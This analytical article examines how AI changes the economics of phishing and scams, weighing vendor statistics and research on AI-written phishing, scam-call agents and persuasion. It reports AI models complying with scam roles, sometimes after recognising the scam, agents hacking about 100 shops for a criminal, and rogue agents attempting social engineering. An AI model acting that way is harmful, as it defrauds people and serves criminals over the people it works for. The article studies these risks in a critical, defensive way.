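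Criminals can also open new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. They use these fake accounts to collect welcome bonuses, exploit promotions and test stolen payment cards. Lindemoen describes a slower method, in which fraudsters combine a real Social Security number with invented details and build up the account until it looks like a loyal customer's. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that such synthetic identities made up 11% of all reported fraud in its 2025 data.

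### What Akamai's login figures mean

Akamai examined login attempts over 30 days in July and August 2026 and rated 26.6% of them high or critical risk. Account verification requests made up 40% of this riskier traffic. If both figures describe the same traffic, about 10.6% of all login attempts were risky verification requests (0.266 × 0.40).

Pogorelec describes the rated attempts as potential threats that require investigation. A customer who logs in from a new phone while abroad might well get a high risk rating, and Akamai's figures don't include how many of the rated attempts were criminal or succeeded.

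The percentage is also a share of login attempts, not of people. If 100,000 customers each log in to a shop once and one program makes 36,000 attempts, the program accounts for about 26% of the login traffic, even though only one criminal is at work and every attempt may have failed.

Lagonsin reads the 26.6% as a sign that attackers may be checking which accounts are real before they start credential stuffing. The 40% figure supports that reading for less than half of the risky traffic. The rest could be credential stuffing already under way, other abuse or false alarms. Lagonsin also presents the finding as part of a shift in tactics, but a single 30-day sample can't show a shift without a comparable figure from an earlier month.

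Other companies' figures are much lower because they measure something else. LexisNexis Risk Solutions classed 1.6% of the transactions it screened in 2025 as attacks by humans, but its transactions include payments and new accounts as well as logins, and it counts bot attacks separately. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, attributed 15.4% of the requests to its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026 to bad bots. Credential stuffing made up 6.7% of that bad bot traffic, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). That comes to about 1% of all requests. But one person can load dozens of pages for every login, so credential stuffing could still be a large share of login attempts.

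Scraping, which means copying content such as prices from websites, accounted for 70.9% of the bad bot traffic in DataDome's data, while fake account creation and payment fraud each accounted for 0.6% or less. Traffic volume is a poor guide to harm, because a bot that copies a million product pages may do less damage than one that empties a hundred accounts.

DataDome also found that AI tools sent more than eight times as many requests to login pages in June 2026 as in January. The increase doesn't measure growth in AI-run account theft, because DataDome counts AI traffic separately from bad bots. AI traffic made up only 1.25% of all requests over the year. Some of the extra requests could come from customers who ask an AI assistant to check an order or book a trip, and some from criminals. A visitor that identifies itself as ChatGPT may also be a different program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly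 two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, reports AI agents on payment and account pages as well, where knowing whom they work for is just as important.

The test in that headline is limited evidence about login security. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular websites. All ten got through on 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% stopped every one. Many businesses deliberately leave their homepages open to search engines and other automated visitors, so a retailer could fail the test and still guard its login form well.

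### Where the two routes merge

In the campaigns that Pogorelec describes from Akamai's report, the two routes often overlap.

| Campaign | What victims saw | What criminals collected |
|---|---|---|
| .shop domains | Fake brand shops | Card numbers, expiry dates and security codes |
| Event tickets | Fake official ticketing and hospitality sites | Payment and personal information, sometimes including identity documents |
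| App marketplace | A counterfeit app store, reached through a social media advert | Sensitive information, through a malicious app |
| Recruitment | Fake job offers on four social platforms | Personal details, through phishing forms |

In all four cases, Pogorelec describes criminals collecting information, as they do in phishing. The shops and ticket sites may well have charged the victims' cards for the orders too.

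As with stolen passwords, criminals have to test stolen card details to find out which still work, then spend the money before the bank blocks the cards. LexisNexis Risk Solutions followed one ring, mostly in South Korea and Japan, that spent July 2025 methodically testing cards from banks in several countries. Another group, based mainly in Venezuela, used a list of 35 valid cards against American retailers over three months. The company doesn't say where either group got its cards, but a network of fake shops would be an obvious source.

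Criminals can therefore make money from one checkout several times. A buyer on a fake ticket site might lose the price of the ticket at once. The criminals could later use the card for something else, then sell the passport details to someone who opens accounts in the victim's name. If the site also asked the buyer to create a login, they could add the password to a credential-stuffing list.

Four campaigns are far too few to represent 6.4 million detections. Companies tend to choose striking examples for their reports, and none of the four is an investment or tech support scam, where victims usually do pay the criminals directly. But if many of the fake shops counted as scams resemble the .shop campaign, the growth in scams includes a lot of data theft.

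### Are criminals moving to scams because they pay directly?

Akamai says criminals are concentrating on more direct ways to make money. This could mean that they are abandoning phishing for scams, or that they are keeping up their phishing and putting more of their new effort into scams.

Criminals do not seem to be moving away from phishing in general. Phishing detections rose by 61% in Akamai's comparison. In the LexisNexis Risk Solutions data, the rate of attacks at login rose by 89% in 2025, mainly in online retail and in gaming and gambling. This increase suggests that criminals still want to steal passwords.

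That login figure is an imperfect test. It covers January to December 2025, so only half of it overlaps with Akamai's period. Passwords from old breaches also stay in circulation for years, so credential stuffing could keep growing even if phishing declined. Still, APWG (2026), the Anti-Phishing Working Group's review of the year, found no fall in phishing either. It recorded 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, while other scams grew rapidly on social media.

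The evidence fits the milder claim better. Scams grew faster than phishing, as they would if criminals were putting most of their extra effort into scams. PYMNTS's *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) also fits that claim, but a share can rise for other reasons. If scams cost victims $40 million and other fraud cost them $60 million, and banks then cut the other fraud to $40 million, scams would go from 40% to 50% of the losses even though the amount lost to them hadn't changed.

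But phishing can earn criminals more than taking payments directly. Suppose 1,000 people reach a fake shop and ten of them pay $60, earning the criminals $600. Another 1,000 reach a fake login page, and 50 enter a password, because people hesitate less to type a password than to pay. If one in 20 of those passwords leads to a theft, phishing earns more whenever the average theft is above $240. A bank account may well hold that much, while a shoe retailer's reward account usually won't. The numbers are invented, but they show why a criminal might keep phishing bank customers and use fake shops to exploit shoe brands.

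Direct payment has advantages that this calculation leaves out. Criminals get the money sooner, and they don't need to find a buyer for stolen passwords or know how to break into accounts. These advantages may matter most to newcomers. If many of the people behind the new scam sites had never run a phishing campaign, scams could double without anyone switching from phishing.

There is also some evidence that criminals are moving from scams to account theft. LexisNexis Risk Solutions reports that attacks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose in 2025 for the first time in several years, and links the growth to attempted account takeovers. The company says businesses had focused on scams in which the victim approves the payment, and fraudsters targeted the weaknesses this left in older protections against account theft. If that is right, criminals choose between scams and account theft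 partly based on which one banks and shops are watching less closely.

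## How AI changes the cost of running a scam

Most people a scammer contacts never pay, so the few who do have to cover the cost of contacting everyone else. For each person contacted:

expected profit = (share who pay × average payment) − cost per contact

A scammer breaks even when the share of people contacted who pay equals the cost per contact divided by the average payment. Suppose victims pay $200 on average. If each contact costs $2, mostly in wages, at least 1% of the people contacted have to pay for the scammer to break even. If software cuts the cost to $0.02, that share falls to 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

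Suppose the scam works on one person in 1,000. At the old cost, the scammer spends $2,000 to take $200 and soon gives up, but at the new cost, the scammer spends only $20 to take the same $200. AI could therefore make many more scams worth running even if its messages were no more convincing than those people write.

Cheap contacts also make small thefts worthwhile. If one person in 100 pays, a scammer who spends $2 per contact must take $200 from each victim to break even, while one who spends two cents needs only $2. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that LLMs were used mainly in low-return schemes that already depended on cheap automation.

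### Why scammers wrote implausible emails

Before LLMs, a scammer could send a million emails for almost nothing but had to answer every reply by hand. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this difference to explain why scammers named Nigeria even though it was already notorious for such scams and they could just as easily have claimed to be in Switzerland. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money on offer, and another 34% named other West African countries.

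Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the implausible story saves the scammer work. Sceptical readers delete the email at once, so most of those who reply are likely to pay. A more believable story would bring more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay. But many would come from people who would correspond for a week and then back out, and the scammer would have to write to all of them.

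In Herley's formula, each attempt costs C and a successful one brings a net gain of G. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if the share who would pay is above C / (G + C). Since G + C is the full payment, this is the same break-even share as before.

If too few people would pay, the scammer has to be selective. In Herley's worked example, the scammer ranks people by how promising they seem, and the ranking puts a would-be payer above a non-payer 90% of the time. A success brings in nine times what a failure costs. When 10% of people would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of them and 18% of everyone else. When only 1% would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else, so most would-be payers escape because finding them costs too much. A tenfold fall in would-be payers therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

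The table shows the results of Herley's model for the 1% case if software makes the conversation 100 times cheaper. The payment is $10 in both columns.

| Per million people, 10,000 of whom would pay | Conversation costs $1 | Conversation costs $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be payers pursued | 3,400 | about 9,850 |
| Other people pursued | about 13,000 | about 640,000 |
| Profit | about $18,000 | about $92,000 |

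The number of victims nearly triples, and the number of people who talk to the scammer without ever paying rises about 50-fold. The exact figures depend on how well the scammer can rank people, but both numbers rise either way. When conversations are cheap, a scammer has much less reason to drive sceptics away. Some scam messages may therefore have become more believable because believable messages now earn more, apart from any improvement in the writing.

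Scammers still need to screen victims if a person has to take over later. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. The insiders said low-level workers do the chatting and hand promising victims to senior staff, who take the money. If software did the chatting, senior staff would still have limited time, so the scammer would screen people at the handover instead of in the first message.

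Herley also suggested wasting scammers' time with plausible targets who never pay. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers a contest in which AI agents pose as victims and scammers use AI to screen them out. A decoy does real damage when it wastes an hour of a scam worker's time, but it may cost the scammer only a cent if it is talking to software, unless it lasts long enough to reach a person.

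### What a short-lived site can cost

A scam site also has a fixed cost, which the criminal has to recover before the site disappears:

profit per day = daily takings − (cost of the site ÷ days online)

A site that costs $100 to build and stays up for 50 days costs $2 a day. If it lasts only 25 days, it costs $4 a day, and the criminal must build it for $50 to keep the same margin. Akamai's average lifespan for phishing campaigns fell from 48.3 days to 22. If that figure describes individual sites, criminals would have to cut the cost of a site by about 54% to keep the same margin.

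The formula assumes that a site earns the same amount every day. Phishing pages that get most of their victims early need a smaller saving than the formula gives.

Many criminals were already spending very little on their sites, so a 54% saving may be harder to achieve with AI than it sounds. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200. If the group behind the 1,200 .shop domains had paid $200 for its shared design, it would have cost about 17 cents a shop, probably less than each domain name.

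AI page-building saves little money for criminals who reuse one design. It would help them more in making their shops look different from one another, which used to mean paying a designer for each version. Investigators would then find it harder to link one shop to the others.

### Which steps get cheaper

AI greatly reduces the cost of some parts of a scam and hardly changes the cost of others.

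| Step | Does AI make it cheaper? |
|---|---|
| Writing messages | Yes, to a few cents each or less |
| Translation | Yes, and a gang can work in languages that none of its members speak |
| Research on targets | Yes, if the target has left enough information online |
| Building pages | Somewhat, because kits were already cheap |
| Conversation | Yes, and this is where many scams use most of their labour |
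| Voice and video | Yes, though speech costs more than text |
| Receiving and laundering money | Little, because someone must still control the accounts and risk arrest |
| Buying adverts | Little, because the platform charges for showing an advert however cheap it was to make |
| Hosting that survives complaints | Little, because few hosts are willing to ignore complaints |

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured the saving on research and writing for spear phishing, which is phishing that uses details about a particular person. The researchers needed about 23 minutes to research a target by hand and another 10 to write the email, averaged over four targets. Their software did both for about four cents.

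AI may save scammers the most money on conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one romance-baiting operation of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on making contact and building trust, mostly by following scripts. These workers probably account for less than 87% of the cost, since the other 13% are managers and specialists who presumably earn more than trafficked workers.

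The costs that AI doesn't reduce limit how far the break-even share can fall. Suppose $1.60 of the $2 per contact in the first example goes to writing and conversation, and $0.40 goes to adverts, accounts and moving the money. If AI did all the writing and talking for free, each contact would still cost $0.40. The break-even share would fall from 1% to 0.2%, a fivefold drop instead of a hundredfold one.

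Jorij Abraham, who runs the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, expects AI to help scammers launder money too. In an interview in F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026*, he describes AI splitting stolen funds into tiny transactions and passing them through crypto mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from. That could make the money harder to trace. But ordinary software can also split payments, and the criminal still needs a way to collect the victim's money and eventually spend it.

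### Drafting text and running several steps

Replacing an LLM that only drafts messages with an agent that also sends them and handles the replies can save a lot of money, even when little human work is left. In the 2024 experiment, a person took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds to check and correct each AI-written email. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, that labor costs about 24 cents per email, or six times the cost of the AI.

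An agent has more chances to fail than a program that only writes. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes agents that could talk to a victim and operate websites. They succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam, and each success cost less than $0.75 on average. The bank transfer scam took 26 actions. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password, and others because it couldn't find its way through a complicated bank website.

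If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes all 26 actions in about 26% of attempts. At 99%, it completes them in 77%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly reduce the cost of a successful scam. The agents in this experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current agents are far more reliable, so the 36% figure is mainly of historical interest.

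### Experiments with phishing emails

Cheaper messages help a criminal only if people believe them. In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had edited until it got past spam filters, and 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

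In F-Secure's report, Abraham gives a click rate of 54% for AI-written phishing and 12% for "standard attempts". This comparison is misleading because it leaves out the human experts, whose phishing also had a click rate of 54%. The figures match those from 2024 and probably come from the same experiment, so they are not a second piece of evidence.

The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join research projects. The AI wrote each person a different email based on their work and interests. Personal detail gave the AI no advantage in this experiment, perhaps because almost any student or researcher might like a research job. It would probably matter more in a mixed group of plumbers, nurses and pensioners, where no single invitation would suit everyone.

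Detail can also backfire, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that the wrong workplace details can expose a scam message, however little it cost to write. Its survey compared AI-written messages containing four levels of workplace information. Participants knew the messages were simulated, and reported how convincing they found them and what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise asked people to rate AI-written and real phishing emails, because sending them to unsuspecting targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Ratings can show that an email looks convincing, but a busy person may click on one they would have found suspicious in a survey.

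A click, the other common measure, also doesn't mean that money was stolen. Heiding and colleagues estimated profits from their experiment, but they had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment. They instead used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%, and took an average payoff of $136 from an industry estimate.

With the Russian wage, their assumptions give the following results:

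- An expert's email takes half an hour and costs about $2.75, so 2% of recipients have to pay for the criminal to break even.
- An automated email costs about 14 cents, including one minute of human time, so 0.1% have to pay.
- With the 2.35% conversion rate, about 1.3% of recipients pay in either case. The expert loses money, and the AI makes a good profit.

If fewer than about one click in 500 led to a payment, the automated emails would lose money too. The real rate could well be that low, since a victim who clicks still has to enter a password or card number, and the criminal still has to get the money out before the bank stops it. Heiding and colleagues also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

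They included the cost of building the software, which they estimated at $16,120 for 260 hours of work. To recover that, a criminal would have to email 10,213 people at the middle conversion rate, or 54,123 at the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%. AI coding tools have presumably made this software much cheaper to build since then.

A later test found far fewer clicks. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists and sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. Each person received one to three emails, so the rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails).

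The test had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more or less effective. The gap between 4.5% and 54% isn't evidence about AI either, because the two experiments used different people and different kinds of email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers about nearly losing money in a real phishing scam not long before. The bank had declined the transaction, but an experiment that counted clicks would have recorded that scam as a success.

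### Experiments with conversations

Many scams depend more on the conversation than on the first message, and software could replace the most labour in long conversations. Gressel and colleagues asked 22 people to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores.

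The study was small, and the comparison wasn't quite even. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their jobs. A professional scammer with months of practice might have done better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, perhaps because it was more attentive or more available. Either would help a scammer, but availability would be weaker evidence of the AI's skill.

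Gressel and colleagues note that installing a free app is a far smaller request than investing $20,000. The participants had also promised to keep chatting, whereas a real target can ignore the first message, as most people do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has a stronger design. In four preregistered experiments, software randomly assigned people to an AI or a human persuader, and participants weren't told which they had. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts, so the romance-baiting study's result probably isn't just a fluke of its small sample. But the experiments tested persuasion in general, and people who change their minds in a chat don't lose money as scam victims do.

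*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a system that makes scam calls without a human caller. The system got sensitive information from 77% of participants who had not been warned about the dangers of disclosing it, and from 33% of those who were well informed. The study estimates that each call costs an attacker $0.39, which works out to about $0.51 per success in the first group and $1.18 in the second. Warnings more than doubled the cost per success, but it was still very low.

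The newest experiment, Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), simulated a scam in which a seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 now and $35 later, and never delivers. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, had ten current LLMs play the seller in 1,200 conversations. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities. The simulated buyer paid in 737 conversations (61%), and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

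When the model went along with the scam, the three more trusting buyer personalities paid 87% to 92% of the time. A guarded buyer, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid only 21% of the time. Some models convinced even this buyer by inventing a name or phone number.

Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took payment in 104 of 120, the most of any model. Since a scammer can choose which model to use, the highest figure is a better guide to the risk than the average. Models acting as sellers showed signs of recognising the scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them.

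The 61% can't be used to predict how real people would behave. Squire's instructions made every buyer want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, and told the buyer that it was in a simulation. Some real buyers have read about this scam, or own a van and don't need delivery.

The cost figure is more useful because it leaves room for a much lower success rate. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, so one $35 payment would cover about 2,300 conversations. Even if real people paid a thousandth as often as Squire's simulated buyers, their payments would cover the cost of the AI.

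The AI is only part of the cost. Squire notes that a real scammer also needs a marketplace listing, an account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a fake social media profile. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace account costs $85 and lasts for 50 conversations. The account costs $1.70 per conversation, more than 100 times as much as the AI, and the scammer needs about one person in 20 to pay to break even. If moderators delete the account after ten conversations, one in four has to pay.

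### The falling price of AI

Several of these costs date from 2024, and AI has become much cheaper since. The research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

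The drop in that example is 750-fold, while a 13-fold drop each year would come to about 47-fold over 18 months. Such wide variation is normal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year, for solving one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold a year, for some levels of performance. A single average is therefore a rough guide to the cost of writing scam messages, which no benchmark of this kind measures.

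Further falls in the price of AI would now barely reduce the cost of a phishing email. Heiding and colleagues paid four cents per email for AI in 2024. If AI prices fell 13-fold a year, that would have dropped to about 0.02 cents two years later. But they also allowed one cent per email for new domain names, because spam filters block senders that use the same one too often. The total would have fallen from five cents to just over one, almost all of it for domain names.

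Cheaper language models can also reduce the cost of phone scams only so far. An automated call cost $0.39 in 2024, and speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that, so a cheaper language model alone could have cut the cost to no less than about $0.28. Speech synthesis has probably become cheaper too, but Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover it.

Cheaper AI could matter most in romance-baiting scams, where a conversation can last for months. In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than direct access to AI models. If AI then cost ten times as much as the workers, a 13-fold yearly fall in its price would have closed the gap in about 11 months. The interviews don't include the size of the gap, and a syndicate might choose a better model instead of a cheaper one. But the gap has probably shrunk a great deal and may already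 have disappeared.

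## What shows that criminals are using AI agents

Eight days before Akamai published its report, two American researchers told *Fortune* that AI agents were changing the economics of cybercrime. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because the tools had "gotten meaningfully better" over about a year at coding and at operating other software. Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, said agents can run day and night at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers".

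Unlike most people quoted on this subject, Ji and Chandrasekaran don't work for companies that sell security products. But their remarks are about breaking into computer systems, while Akamai's statement that AI lowers attackers' costs is about page templates, multilingual lures and evasion. A criminal can get templates and translations from an LLM without using an agent. Ji and Chandrasekaran could be right about hacking even if Akamai is wrong about phishing, and vice versa.

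The idea had appeared before October. In June, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a similar claim from a security company, along with six ways attackers were using AI in practice. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on another study, which found criminals running attack campaigns with autonomous agents.

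### A hacker with $5,000 worth of AI

Chandrasekaran's example was a campaign Reuters had reported two days earlier. It is the best-documented case of a criminal using agents in autumn 2026, because a researcher watched the agents work.

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, explains how Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found the hacker's operation. Fagerland scanned the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, that users had accidentally left exposed. People were using about two dozen of them maliciously, and Fagerland could see what they asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

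The most prolific was a Chinese-speaking hacker who, from 25 September, used agents to attack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and paid for the AI, a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents did nearly everything else. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into about 100. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a flaw in a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit it.

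Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so 100 of them add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time office work, in about three weeks. A person paid $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing emails, would cost $126 for the same 23 hours, not counting failed attempts. A skilled hacker would work faster but expect far more than $5.47 an hour.

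So Chandrasekaran's view of the cost looks right for this campaign. But the $50 covers only the break-in, and the hacker still has to find something worth stealing. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. If one break-in in 20 produced something the hacker could sell, the hacker would spend $1,000 on AI for each one that did.

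NorForge benefits from publicity about attacks like these, but Reuters independently reviewed the Cairn activity and identified the victims, and several companies acknowledged an incident. The larger weakness is that Fagerland found the cases through two dozen exposed copies of one platform. They show what some careless criminals were doing, but not what share of all criminals use agents.

Other cases suggest that this hacker wasn't an exception. Another Cairn user stole a large amount of credit card data, and a third tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In September, it documented a series of agent-driven breaches at 25 companies, in which at least 600,000 card records were stolen.

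### From hacked shops to fake ones

These criminals used agents to attack computers rather than to deceive people. Akamai's figures cover fake shops and copied login pages, which work by fooling a person.

Agent-driven hacking could still affect scams and phishing. Criminals put phishing pages on compromised websites, so easier break-ins give them more places to do it. They can also steal card numbers from real retailers instead of collecting them through fake shops. To collect 600,000 cards, the 1,200 .shop domains in Akamai's report would have had to fool an average of 500 buyers each. If agents make it easier to steal cards from real retailers, some criminals may have less reason to build fake shops.

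An attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, comes closer to the account abuse in Akamai's report. On 18 October its founder, Dax Raad, posted that the company's systems had been under non-stop attack for 48 hours. Forlini describes the attack as the work of an autonomous AI model. It affected 1.4% of users. The attackers got into some user accounts and spent the users' money, and some people lost as much as $1,700. This is account takeover, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Persistence alone is weak evidence of an agent, though, because an ordinary credential-stuffing program can also run for 48 hours without a break.

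Some evidence suggests that agents will try to deceive people when left to themselves. Claims Journal reports that rogue agents AI companies released by accident have attempted "social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving access or information. Because no criminal was directing those agents, the attempts are some evidence of what agents can do but don't show how common the crime is.

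### Phishing services with AI included

Most phishing criminals probably get AI as part of a service they pay for. In phishing-as-a-service, a developer rents out a phishing kit along with servers and support. Some of these services now include AI.

Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes a report by the security company Huntress on device-code phishing. Televisions and other devices without a full keyboard often let their owner log in by approving a short code on a phone or computer. In device-code phishing, a criminal persuades the victim to approve a code for the criminal's device. This logs the criminal in to the victim's account, even if the victim uses the genuine login page and passes every security check.

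Huntress observed nearly 15 times as many of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, an increase of 1,380%. If those figures are totals for each period, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. The technique was presumably rare to begin with, which partly explains the large increase. Huntress links much of the activity to subscription services that combine identity-theft infrastructure, phishing kits and AI-powered workflows.

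SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) makes the more dramatic claim that a single service, EvilTokens, increased its attacks by 1,380%, "largely" because of AI. Axios, which was first to cover the Huntress report, applies the figure to all device-code phishing and attributes the increase to several services. Axios's account is more credible, and in it AI is one part of a package.

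EvilTokens advertises openly on Telegram, with subscription tiers from $600 to $1,500, and offers to personalise each lure for its victim. The advertising shows that criminals think AI will attract customers. It is weaker evidence that the AI works, since a seller of phishing services, like any software company, has an incentive to call its product "AI-powered".

Still, this fits other descriptions of the market. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI-as-a-service* that criminals mostly share prompts, tools and access to commit familiar kinds of fraud on a large scale, and seldom develop sophisticated AI of their own. Axios adds that they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced systems. The Cairn campaign is a partial exception, because its operator got a lot for $5,000.

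AI may also be making fake accounts easier to get. These accounts can cost a scammer far more than the conversation with a victim does. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Human Security, which sells protection against bots, that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to running a scam phone farm. A phone farm is a set of phones that one operator controls with software, so that each looks like a separate person. If Human Security is right, moderators who delete a scammer's account would do less damage to the scammer than they used to, because a replacement would be cheaper.

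### Figures for how common AI is

A few organisations have tried to measure AI's role across many attacks. Their figures cover far more crime than the individual cases do, but it is much less clear that AI was involved.

The most direct attempt to measure AI use in phishing is by Hoxhunt, which trains companies' staff to recognise phishing. PhishFort's *Digital Threat Intelligence Report* cites Hoxhunt's estimates of how many phishing emails show signs of AI assistance. The share stayed under 5% for most of 2025, jumped 14-fold in one month to 56% in December, and was 40% in January 2026. PhishFort concludes that AI-assisted phishing is "now the norm", although by the January estimate most phishing emails had no such signs.

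The jump is suspiciously fast. A 14-fold rise to 56% implies a starting share of 4%, or four emails in every 100. If the other 96 stayed the same, the four had to become about 122 within a month, a 30-fold increase, and then fall back to 64 by January. Thousands of independent criminals are unlikely to have changed their habits that quickly and then half reversed the change. One enormous campaign, a popular kit that added AI, or a change in how Hoxhunt recognises AI-written email could produce this pattern. The first two would be real increases in AI-written email, but they would reflect the choices of a few people.

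Detector errors also matter, especially when the share of AI-written emails is low. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector recognises 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones. It would flag 4% of all emails even if AI had written none of them, so a result "under 5%" could mean almost no AI at all. A result of 40% would mean a true share of about 42%. The rise would therefore be real, even though the starting level was meaningless.

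Netcraft, which finds and removes online fraud, has data closer to what Akamai and Bolster count. In the headline of *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026*, Udinmwen (2026) names "automated AI agents" as one cause of the attacks. But the 40,000 is a count of phishing addresses, not of attacks by AI agents, and an address does not show whether an agent, a kit or a person put the page there.

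Netcraft's customer base also affects what it counts. Netcraft (2026) says it added five of the twelve largest American financial institutions as customers in 2026 and now serves seven of them. Each new bank gives it another brand to search for. Bacudo (2026), in *Netcraft wins five more top US banks as takedowns rise*, reports that Netcraft passed 4.1 million takedowns in early September, more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be at least 45% higher than the 2025 total. Netcraft attributes the increase to AI-driven attacks but also, to its credit, to two causes unrelated to criminals: customer growth and broader coverage of domains, phone scams and social media. It does not say how much each contributed, so AI's share could be large or tiny.

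Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to FBI figures reported in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). The FBI doesn't sell security software, but its statistics on internet crime rely on complaints, and victims can't easily tell what the criminal used. A victim may realise that AI generated a celebrity's face in a video call, but probably won't know whether it wrote a convincing email. The total may therefore miss most scams that used AI-written text, and it may include some in which the victim blamed AI for something a person wrote.

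Surveys of the public are even weaker evidence that criminals are using AI agents, because the nine in ten people who have encountered a scam can recognise that someone tried to cheat them without knowing how. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports that Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, believes AI is making fraud easier and causing scams to soar.

### Why a finished page rarely shows who made it

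Good spelling in a phishing email doesn't show that a criminal used an LLM, because criminals could always copy a bank's real email word for word. People now suspect an LLM because bad spelling used to be a useful sign of phishing. A convincing fake shop is even weaker evidence of AI, since the easiest way to make one is to copy a real shop, including its photographs.

Criminals sometimes leave traces of AI use, such as an LLM's introductory remark pasted in above the message, or comments in the page's code that explain each step the way a coding assistant does. These traces can show that AI was involved in a particular page, but not how common AI use is, because careful criminals delete them and many honest web developers use the same assistants. A scam page may also contain AI-written code only because the criminal copied it from a legitimate shop whose developer used AI.

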